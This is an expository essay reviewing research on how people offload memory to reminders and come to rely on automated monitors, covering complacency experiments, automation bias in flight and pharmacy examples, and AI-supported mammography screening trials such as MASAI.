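*Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on the use of external reminders, which psychologists call intention offloading. It reports that forgotten intentions, which reminders are meant to prevent, make up 50 to 70 percent of everyday memory failures in diary studies.

Much of the research on reminders uses a simple computer task. Participants drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, but must remember to drag a few of them to a different side when their turn comes. They can rely on memory, or they can set a reminder by moving those circles next to the correct side in advance, much as someone might leave a parcel by the front door. In one study, participants forgot roughly 45 percent of these special moves when they relied on memory and roughly 5 percent when they used reminders. Of the devices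 in this section, reminders have the clearest benefit.

People use reminders too much, at least in the laboratory. Gilbert and colleagues describe experiments in which participants could earn 10 points for each item they remembered unaided, or fewer points per item if they used reminders. Someone who remembers 55 percent of items unaided and all of them with reminders can expect 5.5 points per item from memory, so they should refuse reminders at 5 points and accept them at 6. Participants tended to choose reminders even when memory would have earned them more, partly because they underestimated their memory. They also seem to have been avoiding the effort of remembering, since they relied on reminders less when the points were worth real money.

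Older adults did not show the same bias. In one experiment, they overestimated their memory and still did worse than younger people when both groups could set reminders. The people who most need reminders may therefore not set them, and warning them about relying too much on phones and calendars could do more harm than good.

Using reminders may not weaken people's general ability to remember, but people do remember less of the particular things they have stored elsewhere. In an experiment that Gilbert and colleagues describe, using reminders had no effect on how well people later did the task unaided, at least in the short term. In *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading* (2025), one group of participants relied on word lists they had written for two rounds, then had to recall a third list without access to it. They remembered about 2.4 standard deviations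 fewer words than people who had not been relying on lists.

Storing information externally can also free up memory for other things. Dupont, Zhu and Gilbert, in *Value-based routing of delayed intentions into brain-based versus external memory stores*, found that people preferred to set reminders for their most valuable intentions. This also improved their memory for the less valuable ones, even when they had set no reminders for those. The result supports the view that delegation increases control, because people got more done overall than they could by memory alone. However, if their phone's battery runs out, they may forget the most valuable intentions and remember only the less valuable ones.

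A saved list can also be wrong. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio warned that outsiders might take over an automatic routine. Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019) staged a small version of such a takeover in *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*. Students heard lists of about 20 unrelated words and typed them into a computer file. They then counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds with the screen off, got the file back and wrote down the words they had heard. While they were counting after the fourth and last list, a researcher secretly added a word to the file.

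All 72 students in the first experiment copied down the added word. This doesn't prove that they believed it, because 19 of them reported 0 percent confidence that they had heard it. Average confidence was 79 percent when the word was in the middle of the list and 46 percent when it came first. The researchers later told the students that the list might contain an extra word and asked them to pick it out. Only 28 percent succeeded when the word was in the middle, and 53 percent when it came first.

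In a second experiment, 40 students later took a memory test without their files. In 60 percent of cases, they accepted the added word as one they had heard, compared with 66 percent for words that were on the list and 2.5 percent for new words. The false entry had become part of their memories, so by then even a careful student could not have used memory to correct the file.

These students had little reason to be suspicious, since the file had been accurate three times and a mistake had no consequences for them. Someone who found an unexpected payment on a list of bills would probably look harder. A saved list also stores information rather than monitoring anything. But the experiment shows a problem that monitors share. People often check a device against their own knowledge of the task, and using the device can leave them with less of that knowledge.

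### Spelling checkers

Light sensors and automatic payments each do one simple thing, usually correctly. A spelling and grammar checker has to judge each sentence, so it can miss mistakes and flag correct text. In 2005 the information systems researcher Dennis Galletta and colleagues published an experiment that examined these two kinds of error separately. They asked 65 students to correct a business letter in Microsoft Word, 37 with the checker on and 28 with it off.

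The letter contained five mistakes that the checker flagged correctly, five that it missed, and five correct passages that it flagged as wrong. For example, "role-out" should have been "roll-out", but the checker didn't underline it. It underlined "regression" in the correct sentence "Multiple regression was run" and suggested "regressions". A writer who accepted the suggestion then saw "was" underlined too, and could end up with a grammatical sentence that meant something different.

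Students with lower scores on standardized verbal tests missed many of the mistakes that the checker flagged correctly when they worked without it, but with it on they did as well as the stronger students. Both groups did worse with the checker on when it flagged correct passages, because they followed its bad advice. The stronger students had been much better than the weaker students at finding mistakes that the checker overlooked, but with it on they left about twice as many of these uncorrected and lost that advantage.

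The San Mateo Daily Journal reports figures for the 33 undergraduates in the study. Those with higher verbal scores left an average of 5 errors without the checker and 16 with it. For those with lower scores, the averages were 12.3 and 17. Two of these averages are above 15, so the counts evidently include more than the planted problems. The increase was larger for the students with higher scores, who, like the careful professors in Milwaukee, had good habits to give up.

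However, the researchers chose the problems so that the checker was wrong about ten of the 15, so the totals do not show that people write worse letters with a spelling checker. In an ordinary letter, most mistakes might be typing errors that even a checker from 2003 would catch, and someone who types quickly and badly could gain far more than they lost. In another test, however, Word 2003 detected only six of the 20 most common grammatical errors and gave wrong suggestions for two of those. Checkers have since improved and overlook fewer mistakes, but this may also give people less reason to reread what they have written.

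## How attention shifts away from what a reliable monitor covers

A writer who stops rereading a letter because an automated checker has been through it shows automation complacency. Most of the evidence suggests that this happens less from smugness than because people with several tasks give less attention to the one a machine is monitoring. A cook with three pans on the stove and a timer on the oven, for example, watches the pans. Timers are useful mostly because they allow this, and it does no harm unless the timer fails and the cook is too busy to notice.

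### The engine gauges

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a report for the US Navy, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) measured both sides of this shift. Twenty-four young adults worked on three tasks at once, in separate windows on a computer screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre, watched four gauges for abnormal readings, and pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at a set level. For 18 of the 24, the computer took over one task for ten minutes in every thirty.

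People tracked the target better when the computer was handling the gauges or the fuel, and responded faster to abnormal readings when it was handling the target or the fuel. So they did use the attention they had saved, although the benefit shrank with practice. The computer also made small mistakes in whichever task it was doing, such as letting the target drift. People later reported noticing 50 percent of its mistakes in tracking, 40 percent in watching the gauges, and 25 percent in managing the fuel. These figures are rough because each group had six people.

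*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiments on complacency, which used the same simulation and 40 people. In the first experiment, which the Navy report also describes, 24 people did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand over four half-hour sessions while the computer monitored the gauges. The gauges showed 16 faults every ten minutes. When the computer caught a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the stray pointer and press a key. Everyone knew that the computer would miss some faults and that they had to catch these themselves. But the researchers told them to focus on the other two tasks, since the computer was monitoring the gauges.

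In every ten-minute block, the computer caught 14 of the 16 faults for some people and 9 for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9. People whose computer performed consistently caught 33 percent of the faults it missed, while those whose computer alternated caught 82 percent.

The difference was not clear in the first ten minutes, but it became clear in the second block and then grew. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the automatic detection. People who had worked with a consistent computer then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the others did.

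Parasuraman and his coauthors had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who repeatedly encounter something in the same form settle on a view of it early and stop revising it. People would therefore stop revising their view of a computer whose performance never changed, even if it was consistently mediocre. This fits their finding that it made no clear difference whether the consistent computer missed two faults per block or seven. But each group had too few people to rule out a real difference, and a monitor that misses seven faults in 16 is far worse than anything an airline would install.

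Designers still use the result. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) describes a design for handling security alerts that sends a person a sample of the alerts the machine would otherwise have handled alone, partly so that the machine's reliability doesn't appear constant.

In the second experiment of 1993, people only had to watch the gauges. They caught nearly all the faults that the computer missed, and the computer's consistency no longer made a difference. Taking away the other work removed the effect, which would be surprising if reliable machines simply made people lazy. This also suggests that the same automated monitor could be safe with one workload and dangerous with another. Automation that takes over more when people are busy might therefore help. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 25 years of studies of such systems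 and found that they reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance, but neither result directly measures complacency.

### A single failure

The computer in these experiments failed several times in ten minutes, but a good real monitor may fail only once in years. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman therefore published an experiment in which the automation failed only once in half an hour. Most people noticed the failure when they only had to watch the gauges, but only about half did when they also had to track the target and manage the fuel. Fewer noticed it when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. The percentages are imprecise because each person had only one chance to catch a failure, but the task was closer to real supervision than one with seven misses in every block.

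Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers, who might be better at this than students, with an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid worked, it improved their performance and reduced their mental workload. When it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than without it. Eye-tracking showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less.

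In a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects both beginners and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it.

Adding a second automated aid does not always help. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) studied people using a simpler aid alongside a more advanced one in simulated air traffic control. The simpler aid could help when the advanced one failed, as long as the simpler one kept working. If both failed, having both aids could be worse.

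### Looking without noticing

People can miss failures of the automation even when they are looking at the gauges, so the controllers' eye movements may not be the whole explanation. In 1997, Duley and colleagues laid the automated engine gauges over the tracking task, so that anyone following the target was also looking at the gauges. People were still worse at catching failures of the automation than they would have been if they had to monitor the gauges themselves.

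*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes two similar cases. In a 2012 experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people working with an automated assistant called up the information they needed to detect an error, but missed the error and did not know afterwards what the information had been. In a 2007 study of airline pilots by Sarter and colleagues, most pilots scanned the display that shows the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

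Complacency can affect whether people take in what they see, as well as where they look. Eye movements can show that people have stopped looking at something, but not whether they took in what they did look at. In *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* (2025), 34 people went through scenarios that combined manual and automated driving. Those who trusted the automation more looked at the displays inside the car more often and for longer. This is a reason to worry about very high trust, but it doesn't establish how many hazards these drivers would have missed, and drivers can miss hazards even while looking at the road.

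### When people treat monitoring as their main job

An earlier experiment found little sign of complacency. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours, with eight aircraft on each of two flight paths. The students had to spot any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path. For half of the students, a message in the corner of the screen announced these pairs, but it failed to appear for two of the 24, one early in the session and one near the end.

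Students with the aid took an average of 6.6 seconds to find a conflict it had announced, while those without it took about 20 seconds to find a conflict in the first hour and 30 in the second. Students with the aid also caught nearly as many of the conflicts it failed to announce. They caught 35 of 40 (two for each of 20 students), and those without it caught 36 of the same 40.

Students with and without the aid differed most clearly early in the session, although Thackray and Touchstone had expected students to depend on the aid more and more as the session went on. Students with the aid took 28.2 seconds to spot the first unannounced conflict, twice as long as the 14.1 seconds for students without it. By the end, the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, mostly because the students without the aid had slowed down.

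Parasuraman and colleagues later pointed out that these students had only the radar screen to watch, and their own second experiment supports this explanation. Thackray and Touchstone thought motivation had mattered. They had told the students that backing up the aid was an important part of their task, and students in such experiments tend to take the role of controller seriously. Participants in the engine experiment, by contrast, were told to focus on something else. Both explanations can be true, since instructions help determine where people direct their attention.

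The time limits also differed. A conflict stayed on the radar screen for 90 seconds, so a student who took 28 seconds to notice it still counted as having detected it. In the engine experiment, where a fault lasted ten seconds, the same delay would have been a miss. The early delay in the radar study may therefore be the same effect in a task that allowed more time. If so, a monitoring arrangement could look safe because its designers tested only hazards that develop slowly. Thackray and Touchstone were also cautious about their result because their sessions were short. They doubted that anything but long field studies could show how people would behave with a system that almost never failed.

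### Can it be rational to look less?

Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure is not by itself evidence of complacency. Someone with several things to watch has to look away from each of them some of the time, so even a perfect watcher will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. To show complacency, researchers would have to work out how often people should check a device, which is never if the device never fails, and then find that people check it less often than that.

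The engine experiment shows why this objection is serious. Each fault the computer missed was visible for ten seconds. If someone glances at the gauges at regular intervals and always notices what is there, their chance of catching a fault is ten seconds divided by the time between glances. A glance every 30 seconds would catch a third of the faults, almost exactly the share that people with a consistent computer caught. Catching 82 percent would take a glance about every 12 seconds. Catching all of them would take one every ten seconds, or 60 in ten minutes, and people with the better computer would find two faults in those 60 glances. Someone told to concentrate on the tracking and the fuel might reasonably decide that 20 glances are enough.

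An extra look at what the monitor covers is worthwhile if the chance that it reveals a fault, multiplied by the harm that catching the fault would prevent, is greater than the harm from looking away from everything else. Parasuraman and colleagues did not specify how bad a missed fault or a poor tracking score would be, so nobody can calculate the ideal number of glances for their participants.

Their results are still good evidence that people checked too little. The alternating computer missed an average of 4.5 faults per block, halfway between the two consistent computers, which missed two and seven. People who worked with it therefore had no more faults to find on average, but they caught well over twice the share of them. They also did about as well as everyone else at tracking and at managing fuel, so it seems that people with a consistent computer could have caught many more faults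 without doing much worse at their other tasks. A rational checker should also look more often at a computer that misses seven faults than at one that misses two, and there was no clear sign that people did. These last two points both rely on finding no significant difference among 24 people, and an experiment that small can easily miss one.

Some later experiments meet the objection more directly. Manzey and other researchers have used tasks in which it is known exactly what a person must look at to verify a machine's diagnosis, and have found people who looked at less than that. (These experiments concern following a machine's advice, which raises further problems of its own.)

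Rational neglect also depends on knowing how reliable a device is. Suppose a factory worker checks a sensor once a month because it fails about once in ten years, and it then starts to fail every week. Monthly checks were reasonable before but are now far too infrequent, and the worker may take a long time to find that out because they check so rarely. Tan et al. call this kind of problem "silent reliability degradation", in which reliability drops without warning and operators have to infer the change from a few scattered errors while they work.

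Moray and Inagaki's objection matters less for control than for assigning blame. Someone with good reason to check only every ten minutes is not at fault for missing a hazard that lasts ten seconds, but still has no control over it.

### Is complacency a sound concept?

Sidney Dekker and colleagues made a more sweeping criticism in the early 2000s, calling complacency a folk concept that seems to explain an accident but only names it. Investigators conclude that a crew missed something because they were complacent, and the evidence for their complacency is that they missed something. No finding could count against such an explanation. It also directs attention to the crew's character rather than to the cockpit where they worked.

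The criticism fits some official uses of "complacency" well. NASA's manual for classifying aviation incidents defined complacency as a form of self-satisfaction based on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state", but an investigator can rarely establish how self-satisfied a pilot was. Parasuraman and his coauthors noted this definition in 1992 and admitted that the term was poorly defined.

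Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers had since tied complacency to measurable behavior, such as how often people check a display and how many failures they catch with and without automation. The concept also leads to predictions that experiments can disprove. For example, complacency should increase with workload and disappear when monitoring is the only task, and the 1993 experiments found both effects. Thackray and Touchstone predicted that complacency would be worst at the end of a session, but their prediction was wrong.

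This reply is convincing for the laboratory, where researchers can compare the same task with and without a machine. It does little to justify the word "complacency" in accident reports, where that comparison is usually missing. It also doesn't answer Dekker's concern about design. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) gives examples of cockpit displays that failed to show the crew what the automatic flight system was doing, and argues that specifying what an interface should convey is the main job of human factors research. The engine experiment also had a misleading interface, because its green light read "OK" both when the engine was fine and when the computer had missed a fault. Some of what the experiment measured as complacency may have been a reasonable interpretation of that light.

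### Sharing the work with a robot

In all these experiments the machine did the monitoring and people caught what it missed. But in inspection work, two checkers often go over the same item one after the other. The second may make less effort because the first has already checked it. Psychologists call working less hard in a group than alone social loafing. It tends to be worse when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the partner is good at the task, and when the two contributions overlap. All three conditions are common in double checking.

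Cymek and Manzey (2022) found this shift in attention in pairs of people. When the second of two quality inspectors saw that the first made almost no mistakes, the second inspector checked less often over time, and so missed more defects than people who inspected alone.

Cymek and colleagues tested whether a robot partner has the same effect by asking students to inspect 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Each image was blurred except for a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the student examined and for how long. Some students worked alone. The others received boards on which Panda, an industrial robot arm, had supposedly marked the defects in red. They had watched Panda at work and could hear it behind a partition, but it did not actually inspect the boards. The marks were correct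 for all 72 defects in the first three blocks of images, but five of the 24 defects in the fourth block had no mark.

Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and students working with Panda found 3.3. Yet the two groups searched equally hard by every measure the researchers had. Both uncovered around 90 percent of each board, took about 19 seconds per image at first and 11 by the end, and gave similar ratings of their effort and of how responsible they felt. Cymek and colleagues had predicted that students with a robot partner would search less and for a shorter time, but those students did not. The researchers suggest that those students kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what it uncovered, much like the pilots who scanned the mode display.

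The evidence for the difference is fairly weak. It rests on five defects and 42 students, and the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.06. Loafing is also a doubtful name for the difference, since students with the robot reported no less effort or responsibility.

Another explanation is that the students had different experience before the fourth block. Those working alone had spent an hour finding unmarked defects, while those working with Panda had looked at 240 images without seeing one, so they had less practice at finding them and good reason to think there were none. The same adjustment to rare signals that may cause the vigilance decrement might account for the missing defect. If so, a partner that made no mistakes would weaken the second check even if the second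 checker tried as hard as ever.

The robot may still have improved the inspection overall. If students kept Panda's correct marks, the student and robot together caught about 22 of the 24 defects in the last block, compared with about 19 for a student working alone. But a factory that assumed the second check was as good as an independent inspection would overestimate how many defects it was catching.

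Other experiments on working alongside machines have had mixed results. In a 2020 study, Onnasch and Panayotidis had people pack coloured cotton balls into gift bags alone, with another person or with a robot. Those with a robot tended to report the least effort, but they filled as many bags as the others and made no more errors. *Idle Minds*, a series of experiments on human-AI teams, found that the effect of working with AI on people's effort varied with the circumstances.

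Laboratory studies may well underestimate the problem, because participants know they are being studied. Onnasch told Gillham (2023), in *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, that the loss of motivation tends to be much greater in long, routine shifts with little feedback. Cymek wants to test this with skilled workers who share their normal work with robots, because the student participants spent only about 90 minutes on a task that had no consequences for them.

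## How people follow a monitor's advice and its silence

The students inspecting circuit boards with a robot may have assumed that a board without red marks was sound. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's warning, or the absence of one, without looking for other evidence. It overlaps with complacency, but people can show it even when they aren't busy. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 2017 review that found it among clinicians who had only one task, such as looking for cancer on a scan.

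### Omission and commission errors

Suppose a pharmacist uses software that checks each prescription against the patient's record. A woman brings in a prescription for amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. Her record includes a typed note about a severe reaction to penicillin, but the software reads only the coded list of allergies, and nobody added penicillin to that list. No warning appears, and the pharmacist hands over the drug without opening the notes. This is an omission error, a failure to act because the automated monitor gave no warning.

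The next patient is a boy who weighs 41 kilograms, but someone has typed 14 into his record. The software warns that his dose is too high, and the pharmacist cuts it to a third, even though the correct weight is on the prescription and the boy is standing at the counter. Acting on a wrong automated warning or recommendation is called a commission error.

Before the pharmacy had the software, the pharmacist read the notes and checked the weights. Now those checks rarely find a problem the software hasn't flagged, and skipping one saves a minute with no visible harm. Skipping them is partly reasonable, because silence from a good monitor is evidence that a prescription is safe. If 10 prescriptions in 1,000 contain a serious problem and the software catches nine of them, only about one in 1,000 of those that pass without a warning is dangerous. But some risk remains, and the software's silence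 is no reason to ignore a note about a penicillin reaction.

### Experiments with simulated flights

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students followed a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this half that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

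The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. When the aid's instruction was wrong, students followed it 65 percent of the time, although the correct information was on the same screen.

Students with the aid did better over all 100 events, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7 for those without it, according to Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* The published abstract states that students without the aid outperformed those with it, but that is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed. Students with the aid gave about six fewer correct responses on those events and about 11 more on the other 88. The aid therefore made students worse at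 monitoring for themselves but still improved the overall result. If it had failed twice as often and they had relied on it just as much, they would have done worse with it than without it.

The students relied on the aid even though they underrated it. On average, they estimated that it announced 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent. Students who thought it gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of the wrong ones. Their doubt may have led them to check, or they may have noticed more mistakes because they were already checking. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more of the events it failed to announce and followed more of its wrong instructions.

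Professional pilots are also susceptible. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias* (1998), found that among pilots used to computerized cockpits, the more experienced ones were more prone to omission errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulator trials in which a false message announced an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

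Those trials had no comparison group, but an earlier experiment did. In 1992, Mosier and other colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire and a checklist. An automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire, and 75 percent of the pilots using it did so, compared with 25 percent of those using a traditional checklist.

Adding a second person did not significantly reduce either kind of error in an experiment that Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. If two people each missed 31 percent of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time. However, the second student was also busy with up to 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

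Telling students they must verify every message from the aid didn't clearly help, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each one. Teaching them about omission and commission errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but it didn't reduce their omission errors. This may be because a message can remind people of the lesson, while nothing reminds them when the aid is silent.

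### Weak and strong bias

These experiments don't show why people follow bad advice. People may not look at the other evidence, or they may look at it and trust the machine more. To separate these explanations, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. She told them how reliable each source was. Most chose the more reliable source, and when both were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference for the computer.

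This suggests that the students in the simulator followed wrong instructions mainly because they hadn't looked at the gauges. But the imaginary case was much easier, because the students didn't have to find the contrary evidence and knew exactly how reliable each source was, which people seldom know in real life.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In weak bias, a person follows the machine without checking available evidence that contradicts it. In strong bias, the person knows about the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. A pharmacist who cuts a boy's dose on a computer's advice without checking his weight shows weak bias. One who reads "41 kg", looks at the boy and still cuts the dose, thinking the computer must know better, shows strong bias.

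Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues as an example of weak bias. In the experiment, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system. In the simpler cases, wrong computer advice increased omission errors by 33.3 percent and commission errors by 65.8 percent compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have shown the advice to be wrong.

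Their main example of strong bias is a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues with 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the proportion of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, they adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. This improved their accuracy in 29 cases, but in the other 38 they abandoned a correct assessment. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

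Some of these experts may have deferred sensibly because they were unsure of their own estimates. But Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people trust a system too much whenever they rely on it more than its performance warrants, however unsure they feel. In their example, a loan officer hesitantly judges an applicant with an irregular income creditworthy, but an AI system rates the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's training data included too few people with such incomes, but defers because the system has usually been right before.

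This reply works for the loan officer, who knows about a specific weakness in the system that affects this applicant. It is less convincing for the pathologists. Changing their minds helped 29 times and hurt 38 times, a difference that could be due to chance. If they couldn't tell good recommendations from bad ones, it seems unfair to call only the 38 failures biased, because they made the 29 successful changes in the same way.

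A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues provides clearer evidence. People saw a stranger's past choices and then decided whether to cooperate with the stranger. Among those who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6 percent cooperated without advice, and 44 percent did when advised to cooperate, supposedly by an AI. Advice attributed to a human expert had no significant effect. The participants had already seen the contrary evidence and drawn the right conclusion from it, so they can't have followed the AI's advice simply because they failed to look.

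### What each kind implies for blame

Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak bias as negligence when the stakes are high. A pharmacist who doesn't check an easily visible weight exposes the patient to an avoidable risk, even without meaning any harm. But they require the evidence to have been accessible, meaning that someone with the right training could have recognised the contradiction with proper effort. If the pharmacy expects one person to check 400 prescriptions in a shift, much of the evidence is inaccessible in practice, and the employer may deserve more blame than the pharmacist.

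Strong bias is a different failure because the person did look. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people who defer in this way stop treating themselves as competent to decide, and so neglect a duty to use their own judgment. They accept that it can be rational to follow a system that reliably outperforms people at a task they can't check, and that insisting on human judgment there could do harm.

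The distinction can be hard to apply to a real accident. During the 2003 Iraq War, US Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, investigators found that the operators had followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats despite noticing that some of its displays were wrong. Although this looks like strong bias, operators who think a missile may be seconds away have little chance to weigh conflicting information, and Jovchevski and colleagues exclude cases in which workload makes checking unreasonable.

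People may also follow a machine to protect themselves. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, many respondents doubted that software could reliably predict reoffending but preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Teaching them about automation bias wouldn't remove that incentive. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) similarly argue that the term "over-reliance" can misrepresent why people miss things when an alerting system is silent, and that the usual remedies of training and new procedures don't address all the causes.

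### Wrong suggestions to mammogram readers

Breast-cancer screening provides good evidence of both harm and benefit. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes the best-known experiment on harm, which Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen themselves but attributed to a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

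When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, even very experienced radiologists gave the right rating only 46 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for moderately experienced and 20 percent for inexperienced ones.

These figures compare ratings made with good advice to ratings made with bad advice, so they do not show how many of the mistakes the radiologists would have made alone. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's health depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead expert readers, but not how often this happens in a hospital.

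A smaller study tested the effect of an AI's silence on ten British screening readers, who examined 60 cases with and without its prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. The size of the fall is uncertain because the sample was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. Still, the study is better evidence of harm than the larger experiment because it compares the same readers with and without AI.

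### The Swedish screening trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested a real AI system in routine screening in southwest Sweden. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, the AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were about 7 percent of the total.

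The AI also marked suspicious areas on images with scores of 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only at the end of the reading, so they could search each image before seeing which areas the AI had marked.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported that screening with AI found 338 cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women), compared with 262 (5.0 per 1,000) without it. False alarms hardly changed, at 772 with AI and 765 without, and radiologists performed 44 percent fewer readings with AI.

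Screening can detect more cancers without missing fewer dangerous ones, so a better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. In the final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the totals as 82 and 93.

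The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of 20 percent or more in interval cancers. It did so, with a plausible range from a 35 percent decrease to an 18 percent increase. Because that range includes increases, the trial did not establish a decrease, although the university's headline was "fewer missed cancer cases". Large and aggressive interval cancers were also less common in the AI group, but the researchers reported those differences only descriptively.

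The share of cancers detected at screening rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, with interval cancers counted as misses. Most of this increase came from the 76 additional cancers found at screening in the AI group, which had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 additional cancers might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Chance could also account for part of the difference. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which is reassuring, but the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

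### How both findings can be true

Dratsch and colleagues measured what happens when the AI is wrong, whereas MASAI measured the result over all cases, most of which the AI presumably handled well. Suppose an AI marks 90 of 100 cancers and misses ten. If the readers' detection rate on those ten falls from 71 to 39 percent, as in the British study, they miss about three more cancers. Finding four more of the 90 marked cancers would make up for this. Automation bias could therefore have caused some missed cancers in MASAI even though the total number found went up.

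The trial's results for one type of cancer may be a sign of this. Radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers with AI and 40 without it, although they found more of most other types with it. Lobular cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram, so a low risk score might have made a reader less likely to keep looking. But the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance, and an earlier study did not find that AI gives these cancers lower scores.

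The way the AI presented its findings probably mattered too. The radiologists in the 2023 experiment received a finished rating, while those in MASAI received a score and marks on particular areas. A radiologist can check a mark by looking at that spot again. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* had already concluded that bias tends to be greater when a machine recommends a specific action than when it only supports a person's analysis. Sánchez suggests that ease of checking explains why AI has helped more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested this directly.

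The MASAI radiologists did not follow the AI blindly. They were told to call back any woman whose examination fell in roughly the highest-risk 1 percent, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they called back only 38.9 percent of these women. They also learned the results of the follow-up tests, so they could learn when to trust the AI.

The trial's designers wanted the AI to influence the readers, an effect Hernström and colleagues call a "beneficial bias". Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms when they know that an examination is low-risk and search harder when they know that it is high-risk. The design deliberately relies on the pharmacist's reasoning about silence. This works well if the scores are accurate, but it also makes the only radiologist who reads a low-scored examination more likely to miss a cancer in it.

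Another option is to show radiologists the AI's result only after they have recorded their own assessment. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, in which the AI read the examinations independently. Any examination it scored above a set threshold went to a joint discussion, even if no radiologist had flagged it. This prevents the AI's silence from affecting the first reading. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), one radiologist plus the AI found only 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists. The increase in MASAI was 29 percent.

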